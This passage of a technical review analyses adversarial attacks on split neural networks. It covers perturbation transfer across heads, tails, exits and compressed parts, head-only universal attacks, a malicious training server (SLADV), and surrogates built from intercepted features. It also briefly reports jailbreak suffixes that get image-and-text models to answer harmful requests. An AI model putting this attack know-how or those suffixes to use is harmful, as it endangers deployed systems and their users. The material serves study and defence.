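An attacker makes a perturbation for one function, f. The perturbation keeps its full effect as long as the split system still computes f. If the system connects one part of the network to a new component, or uses one part alone, it computes a different function, and the perturbation may have much less effect.

### The same layers on two machines

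Moving the split point doesn't change the operations or their order, so g(h(x + δ)) equals f(x + δ) for any δ. Robust accuracy on a fixed set of perturbed images is therefore the same for every split point, except when an input is so close to a class boundary that a rounding difference between two processors changes the predicted class. The input gradient is also the same, because moving the split only moves layers from one factor of Jᵀ · ∂L/∂z to the other.

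Moving the split point alone gives no protection against altered inputs. If robust accuracy rises while the weights stay fixed, the attack must have changed, perhaps because the attacker lost access to a gradient. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a deeper split point makes a network more robust, but their attacker perturbs z, and a deeper split gives that attacker a different z to perturb. Their result does not extend to images altered before they reach the head.

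Many working systems do change the function, though. Okada and Nishio consider it almost essential to adapt the model in practical split computing, because users' data and connection quality vary. A designer may retrain one part, store its numbers less precisely, insert a bottleneck or attach different layers after the split. Any of these changes can make an existing perturbation less effective.

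### The effect on a new tail

Keep the head and replace the tail, and let L′ be the loss of the new network. A small δ changes the head's output by about Jδ, so the new loss changes by about

ΔL′ ≈ (∂L′/∂z)ᵀ · J · δ.

The attacker chose δ to make the inner product of Jδ and the old tail's gradient large, but the inner product with the new tail's gradient may not be large. To first order, the loss does not change if Jδ is at right angles to the new gradient, and it falls if the angle is wider, which helps the network. An attacker who holds only the head has this problem with every tail.

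In the small network, the perturbation (−ε, +ε) changes z by Wδ = (−3ε, 0), so the original score, s = z₁ − 0.5z₂, falls by 3ε. Now we attach a second tail, which computes the score t = 0.2z₁ + z₂ and assigns class A if t is at least 1. For x = (0.6, 0.4), t is 0.16 + 1.0 = 1.16, so the class is A. The same perturbation lowers t by only 0.2 · 3ε = 0.6ε.

The gradient of t with respect to the input is Wᵀ(0.2, 1) = (1.4, 0.8). The best perturbation for the second tail therefore lowers both inputs, which reduces t by 2.2ε. With the budget of 0.12 that was enough to flip the original network, the results are:

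| Perturbation | Change in s | Change in t | t at ε = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−ε, +ε), made for the original tail | −3ε | −0.6ε | 1.088, class A |
| (−ε, −ε), made for the second tail | 0 | −2.2ε | 0.896, class B |

For this input, the second tail is easier to fool than the original: its prediction flips once ε exceeds about 0.073, compared with 0.1 for the original tail. The old perturbation doesn't flip it until ε reaches about 0.267, so a tester who reused that perturbation would rate the weaker network as the stronger one.

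The old perturbation has 27% of the effect of the best one. Inputs where the two input gradients have the same sign add to the effect and inputs where the signs differ subtract from it, each in proportion to the size of the new gradient, which gives (1.4 − 0.8)/(1.4 + 0.8) = 0.27. This calculation is exact for a linear network but holds only for small changes in a real one, because the loss is not linear in the input.

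### A replaced head

If the head changes and the tail stays the same, the new head's Jacobian replaces J, and the tail's gradient must be evaluated at the new z. In the earlier example, swapping the two rows of W makes the old perturbation raise the score instead of lowering it.

A new head can also protect against new perturbations. If its Jacobian is small in every direction the attacker can use, its output z hardly changes. Protecting the network with a new tail is harder, because the old head has already distorted the tail's input.

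Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the layers on each side of a cut contribute to robustness. They divided ResNet and VGG image classifiers into six modules and trained each network normally. They then reset the modules on one side of a cut to random weights and retrained them on attacked images, keeping the other side frozen. On CIFAR-10, they trained with seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255 and tested with 200-step PGD. They attacked the retrained networks directly, so the results measure robustness and not just whether perturbations made before retraining fail.

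Retraining the early modules made the networks much more robust, while retraining only the late ones did not. In ResNet-18, the gains levelled off once the retrained part included the first seven layers. Siddiqui and Breuel also took networks that were already robust and retrained just the first two modules on clean images, which removed the robustness but had little effect on ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the middle modules mattered as well, although that test covered only ResNet-50 and used a single-step form of adversarial training that needs less computation.

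Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, joined robust early layers to an ordinary tail. They took CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions, and replaced its modules from the input onwards with those of FARE, a version fine-tuned on attacked images. On a set of object photographs at ε = 4/255, standard CLIP had 0% robust accuracy. Replacing the embedding layer, which processes the image first, raised this to 55.0%, and also replacing the first attention module raised it to 80.7%. Replacing later modules added little. These figures measure robustness only if the researchers reran the attack on each hybrid, because perturbations made for standard CLIP might fail simply because the head had changed.

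Nie and colleagues also examined the robust layers and found that FARE's embedding layer suppresses fine detail, where much of an adversarial perturbation lies. FARE's first attention module gives nearly the same output for any picture, so its Jacobian is small. The cosine similarity between the module's output for a plain white image and for random photographs averaged 0.95, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP.

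Other recent experiments also suggest that repairs work best in early layers. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) neutralised the effect of attacks in chosen layers of image transformers. Accuracy was high when this was done in the first layer alone, but stayed near zero when it was done only in the last few. *DeepProv* (2025), which repairs trained networks layer by layer, found that changing a single layer gave about 85% of the total improvement on average, and that early layers were the most useful to change.

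The later layers may also be vulnerable. A repair near the input can compensate for their weaknesses because it stops the perturbation before it spreads. Siddiqui and Breuel found that clean and attacked images already produced different representations after the first block of an undefended ResNet-50, and that the two sets hardly overlapped after the fourth. A tail on a server would have to classify representations unlike those that clean images produce.

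If the split is late, retraining only the server's part will therefore probably give little robustness. Updating the device's part could also remove existing robustness without visibly reducing accuracy on clean images.

### Early exits

A multi-exit network has small classifiers, called exits, at several depths, and it returns the answer of the first one whose confidence passes a threshold. In a split system, an exit in the head lets the device classify easy inputs without contacting the server. The exits share their early layers but have separate classifiers, so a perturbation made for the final output can fail at an earlier exit.

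*NEO-KD* (2023) measured how well perturbations carry over between the seven exits of an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It used images that every exit classified correctly and attacked one exit at a time with 50-step PGD.

| Perturbation made for | Success at exit 1 | Success at exit 4 | Success at exit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 81.6% | 17.8% | 12.9% |
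| Exit 4 | 27.3% | 73.3% | 23.4% |
| Exit 7 | 16.4% | 17.6% | 80.0% |

Perturbations worked better at exits next to the intended one than at distant ones. Those made for exit 7, for example, succeeded 35.6% of the time at exit 6. Over all seven exits, the average success rate was about 77% at the intended exit and 23.7% at the others. Most perturbations in this network therefore did not spread between exits, although *NEO-KD* describes multi-exit networks as highly vulnerable because of such spreading.

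An attacker who knows about the exits can make a perturbation for all of them at once. In *Triple Wins*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) note that the system can escape a single-exit attack by sending the input through another exit, and they propose raising the average loss over all exits. They also describe a compromise, in which the attacker makes one perturbation per exit and keeps the one that raises the average loss most. In the *NEO-KD* tests, the compromise left the same kind of network with an average accuracy of 27.1% over the exits. Raising the average loss directly left 18.1%, using 100 steps instead of 50.

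AutoAttack, a standard attack suite usually stronger than PGD, left 38.0% accuracy in the same comparison. A tester who relied on it alone would have overestimated this network's robustness.

The choice of exit also matters for defence. Hu and colleagues trained a three-exit network for handwritten digits on perturbations made only for the final exit. It kept 98.1% accuracy under attacks on the second exit but only 60.5% under attacks on the first. Without adversarial training, perturbations made for the first exit alone reduced the network's accuracy to 6.6%, so the attacker did not need to average the exits' losses.

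### Quantised and compressed parts

*Quantization Aware Attack* (2023) names two obstacles to reusing a perturbation on a network with a different numerical precision. One is quantisation shift, where rounding changes the values the attack relied on, as it did in the small network. The other is gradient misalignment, where the two networks' gradients point in different directions.

With 8-bit storage, both effects are usually small. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) compared full-precision and compressed versions of two networks that identify from brain signals which of four movements a person is imagining. It measured transfer efficiency, the loss of accuracy from reused perturbations divided by the loss from perturbations made for the target. A value of 1 means that reused perturbations reduce accuracy as much as those made for the target.

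| Network and compression | Original to compressed | Compressed to original | Cosine between gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet, 8-bit | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| EEGNet, half the weights removed | 0.963 | 0.928 | 0.921 |
| ShallowConvNet, 8-bit | 0.979 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| ShallowConvNet, half the weights removed | 0.897 | 0.904 | 0.901 |

Pruning, which removes weights, reduced transfer more than 8-bit storage did, and it also changed the gradients' direction more. Rehman and Shafique treat this as a correlation, since the link was not consistently significant across people within each type of compression. For the pruned EEGNet, 86% of the gradient signs matched the original's. If all entries were the same size, the old perturbation would keep only about 72% of its effect on the loss. The difference in accuracy was much smaller than this reduction, perhaps because the mismatched entries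 were small and many inputs change class well before the perturbation reaches its full effect.

Neither quantization nor pruning protected the networks against new attacks. The original EEGNet, its 8-bit version and the version with half its weights removed all scored 57% to 58% on clean signals, and PGD reduced their accuracy to between 22% and 24%. The version with 70% of its weights removed scored only 26% on clean signals, where guessing gives 25%, so its 24% accuracy under attack doesn't show that pruning protected it.

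*Breaking TinyML* (2026) tested real 8-bit hardware on images with and without people. FGSM perturbations transferred slightly better to the hardware than to the full-precision model, and PGD perturbations slightly worse. The paper attributes these small differences to randomness in the attacks.

Much coarser rounding does reduce transfer. *TREND* (2020) reduced input images to one or two bits per colour channel and found that few perturbations made for other networks worked on the resulting models. Transfer was also highly asymmetric, so failure in one direction is weak evidence of failure in the other. Attackers can also adapt to coarse rounding. *Quantization Aware Attack* reports that perturbations made on a very low-precision surrogate transfer better across architectures, and that fine-tuning the surrogate at several precisions improves transfer further.

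### Sub-models used alone

A sub-model can itself be a network, made from some of a larger network's weights. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021) searched randomly initialised networks for sub-networks that are robust before their weights are trained. Perturbations made for the full trained network transferred poorly to these sub-networks. Perturbations made for one sub-network also transferred poorly to others of the same size that came from different random initialisations.

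*Dynamic Stochastic Ensemble with Adversarial Robust Lottery Ticket Subnetworks* (2022) used sub-networks from several architectures. Those based on WideResNet-32 were 5.7 to 9.3 percentage points more accurate under perturbations made for ResNet-34 sub-networks than under perturbations made for themselves. The difference was only 2 to 5.9 points when the perturbations were made for sub-networks based on WideResNet-38, which is more similar to WideResNet-32.

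The perturbation lost more of its effect on these sub-networks than on the pruned EEGNet. This is probably because pruning and fine-tuning a trained network leaves its function similar, whereas a search through random weights can find quite a different function. The share of weights two networks have in common is therefore a poor predictor of how well a perturbation transfers between them.

### Why perturbations often transfer anyway

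Networks that learn the same task from similar data tend to compute similar functions, even if their internal values look unrelated. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof that internal differences alone do not stop an input perturbation from transferring between networks. If a network computes its score as w · z from an internal representation z, then z can be replaced with Q⁻¹z and w with Qᵀw, for any invertible matrix Q. The two changes cancel, so the score is the same for every input and any input perturbation keeps its full effect.

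A perturbation added to z itself does not carry over in this way. It changes the original score by w · δ and the new one by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation of H numbers, the best perturbation for the first network keeps on average only about √(2/(πH)) of its effect, which is less than 2% for H = 2,048, and it is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. Retraining the head and tail together may therefore produce a completely different z but leave the network just as exposed to altered images.

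Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. Image perturbations made for one network worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Perturbations of the internal layers mostly failed to transfer, though those at the first layer occasionally had partial success. The test was narrow, using 20 images from one class, one target class and large perturbation budgets.

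*NEO-KD* provides more direct evidence that similar functions increase transfer. When training also made every exit copy the last exit's predictions, the average attack success rate at exits the attack didn't target rose from 23.7% to 33.4%. A different method, which gave the exits different patterns of wrong answers to learn, lowered it to 20.1%. The architecture and images were the same in all three cases.

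Sharing a component increases transfer only if the perturbation passes through it. Gupta and colleagues made text suffixes that get image-and-text models to answer harmful requests. They tested a suffix made on two models against 14 others, and its success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model. It tended to work better on models with the same language component, but sharing the image component made little or no difference. The test included no images, so the image component had nothing to process.

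Transfer also depends on how much effect a perturbation can lose and still succeed. In the two-tail example, the old perturbation keeps only 27% of the best possible effect, but at a budget of 0.3 it still lowers t to 0.98 and flips the second tail as well. The same reasoning may explain the results for adversarial patches, which alter a small area of an image heavily instead of changing every pixel slightly. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) found that patches remained effective when moved between ResNet and VGG networks and across precisions from 32 bits down to 2. Rehman and Shafique found that transfer efficiency approached 1 at larger budgets, where both new and reused perturbations destroyed most of the accuracy.

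## Attacks by someone who holds only one part

The perturbations in the previous section were made on complete networks, but an attacker who holds only one part of the target has no complete network. If the system also hides its output, the attacker cannot estimate the missing part of the gradient from queries. Published attacks use other information, such as a few dozen labelled pictures, the messages that pass through a server during training, or recorded copies of z.

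### The missing sign

In the small network, an attacker who holds the head knows W and can calculate which input change moves z furthest. Raising one input by ε and lowering the other moves z by 3ε, while changing both in the same direction moves it by only about 2.2ε. The attacker therefore chooses (ε, −ε) or (−ε, ε). For the input (0.6, 0.4), which is in class A, (−ε, ε) flips the class once ε exceeds 0.1. The opposite change raises the score by 3ε and makes class A more secure. Both move z equally far, so the attacker cannot tell from W which one to use.

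Measuring the disturbance differently does not help. Two of the attacks below minimise the cosine similarity between the old and new representations, which means turning z through the largest possible angle. With ε = 0.12, the small network gives:

| Input | Change | Cosine between old and new z | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4), class A | (−ε, ε) | 0.966 | −0.06, class B |
| (0.6, 0.4), class A | (ε, −ε) | 0.983 | 0.66, class A |
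| (0.4, 0.6), class B | (−ε, ε) | 0.937 | −0.66, class B |
| (0.4, 0.6), class B | (ε, −ε) | 0.951 | 0.06, class A |

The change (−ε, ε) turns z further for both inputs. It fools the network on the first input but pushes the second deeper into its own class.

Labelled examples can supply the sign. Suppose the attacker knows that (0.6, 0.4) is in class A and (0.4, 0.6) is in class B. The head turns them into (0.8, 1.0) and (0.2, 1.0), so the class B example has the lower z₁. The gradient of z₁ with respect to the input is the first row of W, (2, −1). The attacker therefore lowers x₁ and raises x₂ to turn A into B, which is the correct direction. This amounts to using a crude tail that scores inputs by z₁ alone. The real tail also uses z₂, but its input gradient has the same signs.

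An unlucky choice of examples can give a wrong sign. The second tail from the previous section scores inputs by 0.2z₁ + z₂ and puts the input (0.6, 0.4) in class A and (0.4, 0.4) in class B. The difference between their representations is (0.4, 0.2), and multiplying it by the transpose of W gives (1.0, −0.2). An attacker following these signs would lower x₁ and raise x₂, although the best change for this tail lowers both. With (0.5, 0.3) as the class B example, the product is (0.4, 0.1) and both signs are right.

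The sign matters less when there are many classes and the attacker is satisfied with any wrong answer. In a network with two classes, A and B, a fixed change that pushes every input towards B can only fool the network on inputs from A. With 1,000 equally common classes, a change that pushed every input into one class would fool the network on 99.9% of inputs.

### A universal perturbation from the head

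Rossolini and colleagues' edge-only attack uses labelled pictures in a similar way. The attacker can read the head's weights and backpropagate through it, but never sees the tail or the output and does not know the full list of classes. The attacker chooses a target class, then collects 50 pictures that show it and 1,000 that do not. The 1,000 pictures need no further labels. The attack produces a universal perturbation, which the attacker can compute once and add to any input.

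The attack has three stages:

1. Run the pictures through the head and record the output of several layers, up to and including the split point.
2. For each recorded layer, train a small classifier to distinguish the target class from everything else.
3. Using another 1,000 pictures, search for a single perturbation that makes all of these classifiers report the target class.

Let hₗ be the head up to layer l, and let cₗ be the classifier for that layer. For a picture x, the search direction is

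Φ(x, δ) = Σₗ ∇cₗ(hₗ(x + δ)) / ‖∇cₗ(hₗ(x + δ))‖,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to δ and ‖·‖ is its length. The attacker adds up Φ over a batch of 100 pictures, moves every pixel of δ by 2/255 along the sign of the total, and clips δ to the budget. The search goes through the pictures 20 times.

Dividing by the length stops one layer from dominating the others. It also gives every picture the same weight, which probably explains why it helps even when there is only one layer to use. With one layer, normalising reduced ResNet50's accuracy under attack from 37.0% to 33.1%. Rossolini and colleagues use several layers because a classifier trained on deep features from only 50 target pictures tends to overfit. On MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, an attacker with three quarters of the layers reduced accuracy to 30.2% without either measure and to 14.3% with both. The combination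 is not always best. With half of ResNet50, accuracy was 23.4% with normalising alone and 29.0% with both.

The classifiers also have to be simple. Each has one convolutional block and two fully connected layers, and the attack became weaker when Rossolini and colleagues added more convolutional blocks. A larger classifier's gradient depends more on processing that the real tail does not share.

### Accuracy by split depth

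Rossolini and colleagues split each network at four depths. At depth 1/4, the head ends after the first main block of layers, and at 4/4 it includes everything except the final classification layers. The table gives the accuracy under attack on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, with tench (a fish) as the target class. Without an attack, these networks classify more than 70% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The values for 16/255 come from the differences the paper reports between this test and a second one with other pictures.

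| Network | Budget | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 10/255 | 33.1% | 29.0% | 29.7% | 22.4% |
| ResNet50 | 16/255 | 19.5% | 8.8% | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 10/255 | 12.3% | 15.3% | 14.3% | 10.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 16/255 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| VGG16 | 16/255 | 13.3% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

A deeper head helps the attack against ResNet50 and VGG16, but the first quarter of the network is enough against MobileNetV2. The target class also makes a large difference. Perturbations aimed at "warthog" or "crab" were weaker, especially with a shallow head. An attacker who never sees the output cannot tell which class works best on the attacked network, although they could try several on their own network.

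A second version of the attack needs no target class or labels. It searches for the universal perturbation that most reduces the cosine similarity between the head's outputs for clean and perturbed pictures. The next table compares this perturbation with one made with full knowledge of the network and with the best one transferred from another network. Rossolini and colleagues do not state the budget for this comparison.

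| Accuracy left on | Head 1/4 | Head 2/4 | Head 3/4 | Head 4/4 | Full knowledge | Best borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 11.2% |
| ResNet50 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 8.7% |
| VGG16 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 8.8% |
| Wide-ResNet101 | 21.0% | 10.3% | 4.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 20.0% |

For three of the four networks, the first quarter of the layers was about as useful to the attacker as the whole network. Perturbations borrowed from another network were nearly always weaker. For example, those from MobileNetV2 left Wide-ResNet101 with 63.3% accuracy. An attacker also would not know in advance which network to borrow from.

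These results fit the finding in the previous section that clean and attacked pictures already have different representations after the first block of an undefended ResNet-50.

### Inputs drift to the wrong target

An attacker who holds only the head has much less control over which wrong answer the network produces. The next table shows how often the network assigned perturbed pictures to the chosen class, brain coral.

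| Share classified as the target | Head 1/4 | Head 2/4 | Head 3/4 | Head 4/4 | Full knowledge | Best borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 7.0% | 67.7% | 97.9% | 34.4% |
| ResNet50 | 0.1% | 10.3% | 38.6% | 90.2% | 94.3% | 59.9% |
| VGG16 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 44.6% | 80.4% | 96.9% | 66.1% |
| Wide-ResNet101 | 0.2% | 7.8% | 40.9% | 74.5% | 89.2% | 36.8% |

An attacker who holds only a shallow head can rarely get a picture classified as the target class, but the errors are far from random. Without an attack, the most common prediction among the 5,000 test pictures appeared only about ten times. Under attack, predictions concentrated heavily on a few classes other than the target, even when the attacker had only the first quarter of the layers.

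Rossolini and colleagues followed a perturbed picture through the layers of ResNet50 and MobileNetV2. A perturbation made from the early layers moved the picture's representation close to those of the target pictures in those layers, but not close enough in the deeper ones. This is probably because early layers mostly represent edges and textures, which many classes share. A texture that distinguishes brain coral from other pictures in the first block may count as evidence for a different class in deeper layers.

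This drift may not matter to an attacker who only wants a camera to miss things. An attacker who needs a particular answer, such as being identified as a specific person, would need a deep head or another source of information. Rossolini and colleagues suggest that an attacker might eventually reach one class by aiming at another, but the attacker would have to know which class each perturbation leads to, and cannot learn this from the head alone.

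### How realistic the head-only attack is

An attacker could plausibly gain access to the head on wearable devices or devices in public places, such as traffic cameras, because their owners can rarely guard them as well as a server. The attacker has to extract the weights, so this form of the attack does not apply to a head that stays secret inside a TEE. The perturbation also has to reach the head's input. The tests added it digitally to every picture, which an attacker who controls the device could do. That attacker could often change z directly as well, as the next section describes. The tests did not cover the harder case of showing a perturbed object to an untouched camera.

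The pictures are easy to obtain. In the main tests, they all came from ImageNet's validation set, so they resembled the networks' training data. When Rossolini and colleagues instead used CIFAR-10 pictures for the non-target classes, the networks' accuracy under attack rose by at most 9.4 percentage points, and in one case it fell.

Vision transformers, which classify pictures with attention layers, were more robust at the same budget of 16/255. With a head of depth 1/4, the attack left the smaller transformer with 37% to 48% accuracy and the larger one with 53% to 57%, depending on the target class. Random noise with the same budget left them with 71.6% and 76.1%, respectively.

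Rossolini and colleagues also trained three networks to resist universal perturbations on CIFAR-10, using a budget of 8/255, and then attacked them at 16/255. Averaging their results over the ten target classes gives:

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Head 1/4 | Head 4/4 | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 83.3% | 55.5% | 26.0% | 27.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 83.4% | 41.9% | 21.6% | 24.7% |
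| VGG16 | 85.0% | 34.4% | 13.4% | 15.1% |

In this test, having only the first quarter of the layers makes the attacker much less effective. The test used only the targeted version of the attack, so the untargeted version might do better. The attack budget was also twice the training budget, so the results are weak evidence of how these networks would perform against attacks at the strength they were trained for.

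### Public encoders with a private tail

Many image classifiers combine a pretrained encoder that anyone can download with a small tail that the owner trains for their own classes. If the owner leaves the encoder unchanged, an attacker who knows which encoder it is can get the head without access to a device.

The edge-only results at depth 4/4 are the closest guide to how well a private tail protects a network, since the hidden tail then contains only the classification layers. In the comparison above, the untargeted attack reduced accuracy to between 0.2% and 2.3%, and the targeted attack put 68% to 90% of pictures in the chosen class. A private tail on its own is therefore likely to give little protection against untargeted attacks.

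The comparison is imperfect because the head and tail in those tests were trained together on the same 1,000 classes. A private tail may ignore some of the encoder's features, so a perturbation that mainly changes those features would have less effect. If the owner fine-tunes the encoder, the head will also differ slightly from the attacker's copy. The copy is then a surrogate, and the attack's success depends on how much fine-tuning changed the gradients.

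### A server that holds the middle

Split learning divides a network during training. In the U-shaped form, each client keeps the first and last layers and a server runs everything in between, so neither the pictures nor their labels leave the client. Research on the security of this arrangement has mostly looked at threats other than altered inputs to a finished model. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) sorts attacks into data reconstruction, label inference, property inference and model manipulation, with no separate category for altered inputs.

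*On the Robustness of Split Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies a server that helps train a network and later attacks the finished version. After training, the server gives its layers to the clients, who assemble the complete network and use it, perhaps for medical diagnosis. The server's operator could then profit from false diagnoses, for example through insurance payments.

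The server receives every z that the clients send, but not their pictures, labels or list of classes. It holds most of the network, though. In the main test, which used ResNet18, the clients had the first two layers and the last one, and the server had the other 15.

The attack, called SLADV, has two stages. During training, the server runs its own unlabelled pictures through a small substitute head and trains the head to produce outputs close to the z it has just received. After training, the server joins the substitute head to its own layers and looks for a perturbation that lowers the cosine similarity between the joined network's outputs for the clean and perturbed pictures. This second stage doesn't use the clients' last layers.

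Fan and colleagues argue mathematically that the perturbation will raise the loss even though the server does not know the last layers. They assume that these layers are nearly linear and that an all-zero output from the server gives a large loss. Moving the output back towards zero should then raise the loss. But lowering the cosine similarity mainly moves the output sideways. If a vector of length 1 turns by 0.1 radians, its tip moves about 0.1 sideways and only 0.005 backwards. The sideways movement can raise or lower the loss, so the sign problem remains.

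Training the substitute has a similar weakness. The argument requires the real and substitute heads to give similar outputs for the same picture, but the server never sees the clients' pictures, so it has to compare the substitute's output for its own picture with the z of a different picture. A substitute that returned the average z for every picture could do well on this measure, but its Jacobian would be zero.

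The evidence for SLADV is therefore experimental. The target was a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the server's pictures came from four different data sets.

| Server's pictures | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 14.1 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.5 |
| 1,024 | 29.2 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 27.4 |
| 4,096 | 27.8 | 29.9 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| 8,192 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 34.3 | 33.2 |

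The entries are accuracy losses in percentage points. The server did not need images like the clients', since CIFAR-100 images often worked better than CIFAR-10 ones. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the low-level features that early layers learn from many kinds of images.

Much of the effect depends on interfering with training. The server adds the gradient of its own similarity loss to the gradient it returns to the clients, multiplied by a weight α, and this pulls their head towards the substitute. With CIFAR-100 pictures, the results were:

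| Weight α | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.4% | 15.2 points |
| 1, the default | 78.2% | 35.2 points |
| 100 | 77.3% | 41.6 points |

A server that only watched the training would be in the first row. According to Fan and colleagues, clients cannot recognise the tampering from the gradients alone. They might notice the lower accuracy, but only if they had an honest training run to compare it with.

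The perturbations were also very large, with a budget of 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. With the default settings, the network still classified about 43% of the pictures correctly.

Fan and colleagues used a single-step attack, which they describe as starting from a perturbation of zero. At that point the clean and perturbed outputs are identical, so their cosine similarity is at its maximum and its gradient is zero. To work, the attack would need a different starting point, such as a little random noise. They did not compare the attack with random noise of the same size, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the size of the perturbation alone.

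SLADV lowered the network's accuracy by 30 to 32 points, compared with 19 to 25 points for two ordinary transfer attacks. The transfer attacks trained a complete surrogate on labelled CIFAR-10 pictures. Each used the settings from its original publication, so the budgets may not have been equal.

Keeping more layers on the client weakened SLADV. On images of house numbers, the accuracy loss it caused fell from 27.8 to 13.6 points as the clients' first part of the network grew from depth one to depth four. A deeper substitute head raised the loss back to 17.7 points. Keeping more layers also requires more computation from the clients.

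### An attacker who sees only z

An attacker who holds no layers may still be able to read z. *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning* (Rossolini, Brau and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this could happen. In the first, the head runs inside a TEE and the traffic is encrypted, but a side channel leaks either z or the encryption key. Such a leak may be too slow to reveal all the weights. In the second, a company provides both parts as a service, and a paying user can legitimately see z. That user could prepare attacks on other customers.

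The attacker sends known pictures through the system, records z for each one, and trains a surrogate to reproduce those values. Papernot and other researchers had already trained surrogates on a target's outputs, and the recorded z adds a second set of values to imitate. Before training, the attacker has to work out the shape of z, because a convolutional network produces a stack of small grids, called channels, but the device sends them as one long list of numbers.

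Neighbouring points in a grid tend to vary together. Points in adjacent rows are one grid width apart in the list, so the correlations between entries repeat at that spacing. If z has 16,384 numbers and the correlations repeat every 16 entries, the width is 16, and a square picture suggests a height of 16 as well. Dividing 16,384 by 16 × 16 gives 64 channels. Rossolini and colleagues recovered the correct width in every case they tested with 512 recorded representations. Smaller samples gave noisier patterns.

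The attacker then takes a standard network, chooses a split point in it and inserts a few layers that convert its representation to the shape of z. Training minimises

0.5 · ‖z_target − z_surrogate‖² + 0.5 · (output loss).

The output loss depends on what the attacker can see. The attacker trains the surrogate to match the probabilities the service returns, or to predict the class if the service returns only that. An attacker who sees no output uses the true labels of the pictures instead. After training, the surrogate is a complete network that the attacker can differentiate, so PGD works on it as usual.

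In the main tests, the attacker had 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that the target had not seen in training and used VGG16 as the surrogate. In one comparison with a perturbation budget of 8/255, PGD fooled the target 96% of the time when the surrogate was trained on z and 61% of the time when it was trained without it. For an attacker with no access to outputs, Rossolini and colleagues report an improvement of 27% at the same budget.

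The recorded z also helped attacks that combine a surrogate with queries. The next table shows the success of one of them, GFCS, against ResNet56. GFCS could make up to 100 queries per picture, and the limit of 1.0 applied to the total length of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel.

| Surrogate's output training | Without z | With z |
|---|---|---|
| Target's probabilities | 69.6% | 96.7% |
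| Target's predicted class | 66.3% | 93.5% |
| True labels only | 67.4% | 95.7% |

Here, z helped much more than the target's outputs in training the surrogate. A surrogate trained with z and true labels worked better than one trained with the target's probabilities but without z. Hiding outputs while the attacker trains the surrogate would therefore achieve little if z remained visible. GFCS still queries the target, so even the last row requires an attacker who can see outputs during the attack. When the attacker had access to probabilities, successful attacks needed an average of 11 queries with z and 25 without it.

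On SVHN, the gain from adding z depended on the target and on the depth of the split. At 8/255, a surrogate trained without z fooled VGG16 69% of the time. Adding z from the first, second or third block raised this to 86%, 90% and 94%. Against MobileNetV2, the surrogate without z succeeded 74% of the time. Adding z from the first block did not help (73%), but adding z from the third block raised success to 88%.

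The attacker also has to guess how deep the target's split is. If the target is split late and the surrogate very early, imitating z can make the attack less successful than ignoring z, because the surrogate's few early layers have to reproduce features that the target computes with many. Rossolini and colleagues found that surrogates with higher accuracy on clean pictures usually produced more transferable perturbations. An attacker can therefore train surrogates with several split points on the same recorded data, without further queries, and keep the most accurate one.

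The most demanding assumption is that the attacker has thousands of matched pairs of pictures and representations. A user of the service can produce them easily. An eavesdropper who intercepts other people's traffic has z but may not know which picture produced it, and would have to send their own pictures through the device or get the originals some other way. The attacker also needs pictures similar to those the target normally handles, and in these tests they came from the target's own test set. The tests used small pictures in ten classes and surrogates trained from scratch, so the size of the gain on large networks is uncertain.

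## Attacks on the data sent between the parts

An attacker who changes z on its way to the tail does not need a gradient through the head. This changes the tail's input directly, so the attacker can ignore the Jacobian J and any rounding step or hidden layer before the split point. The attacker still needs ∂L/∂z or a substitute for it.

For an input with true class y, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

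g(z + δ) gives a class other than y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is either the largest change to any single number in z or the overall length of the change. In the small network, z is (0.8, 1.0) and the score is s = z₁ − 0.5z₂ = 0.3. The attacker can lower z₁ by ε and raise z₂ by ε without using W. Together these changes reduce s by 1.5ε, so the class flips once ε exceeds 0.2.

### Finding a direction without the head

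The simplest case is an attacker who knows the tail and can read z before changing it. *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* (2026) assumes such an attacker, as a worst case, for radio systems in which one neural network turns a picture directly into a signal and another turns the signal back into a picture. The attacker knows both networks and sees every received signal. An attacker who does not know the tail can estimate ∂L/∂z from queries or train a surrogate, as described in the earlier sections.

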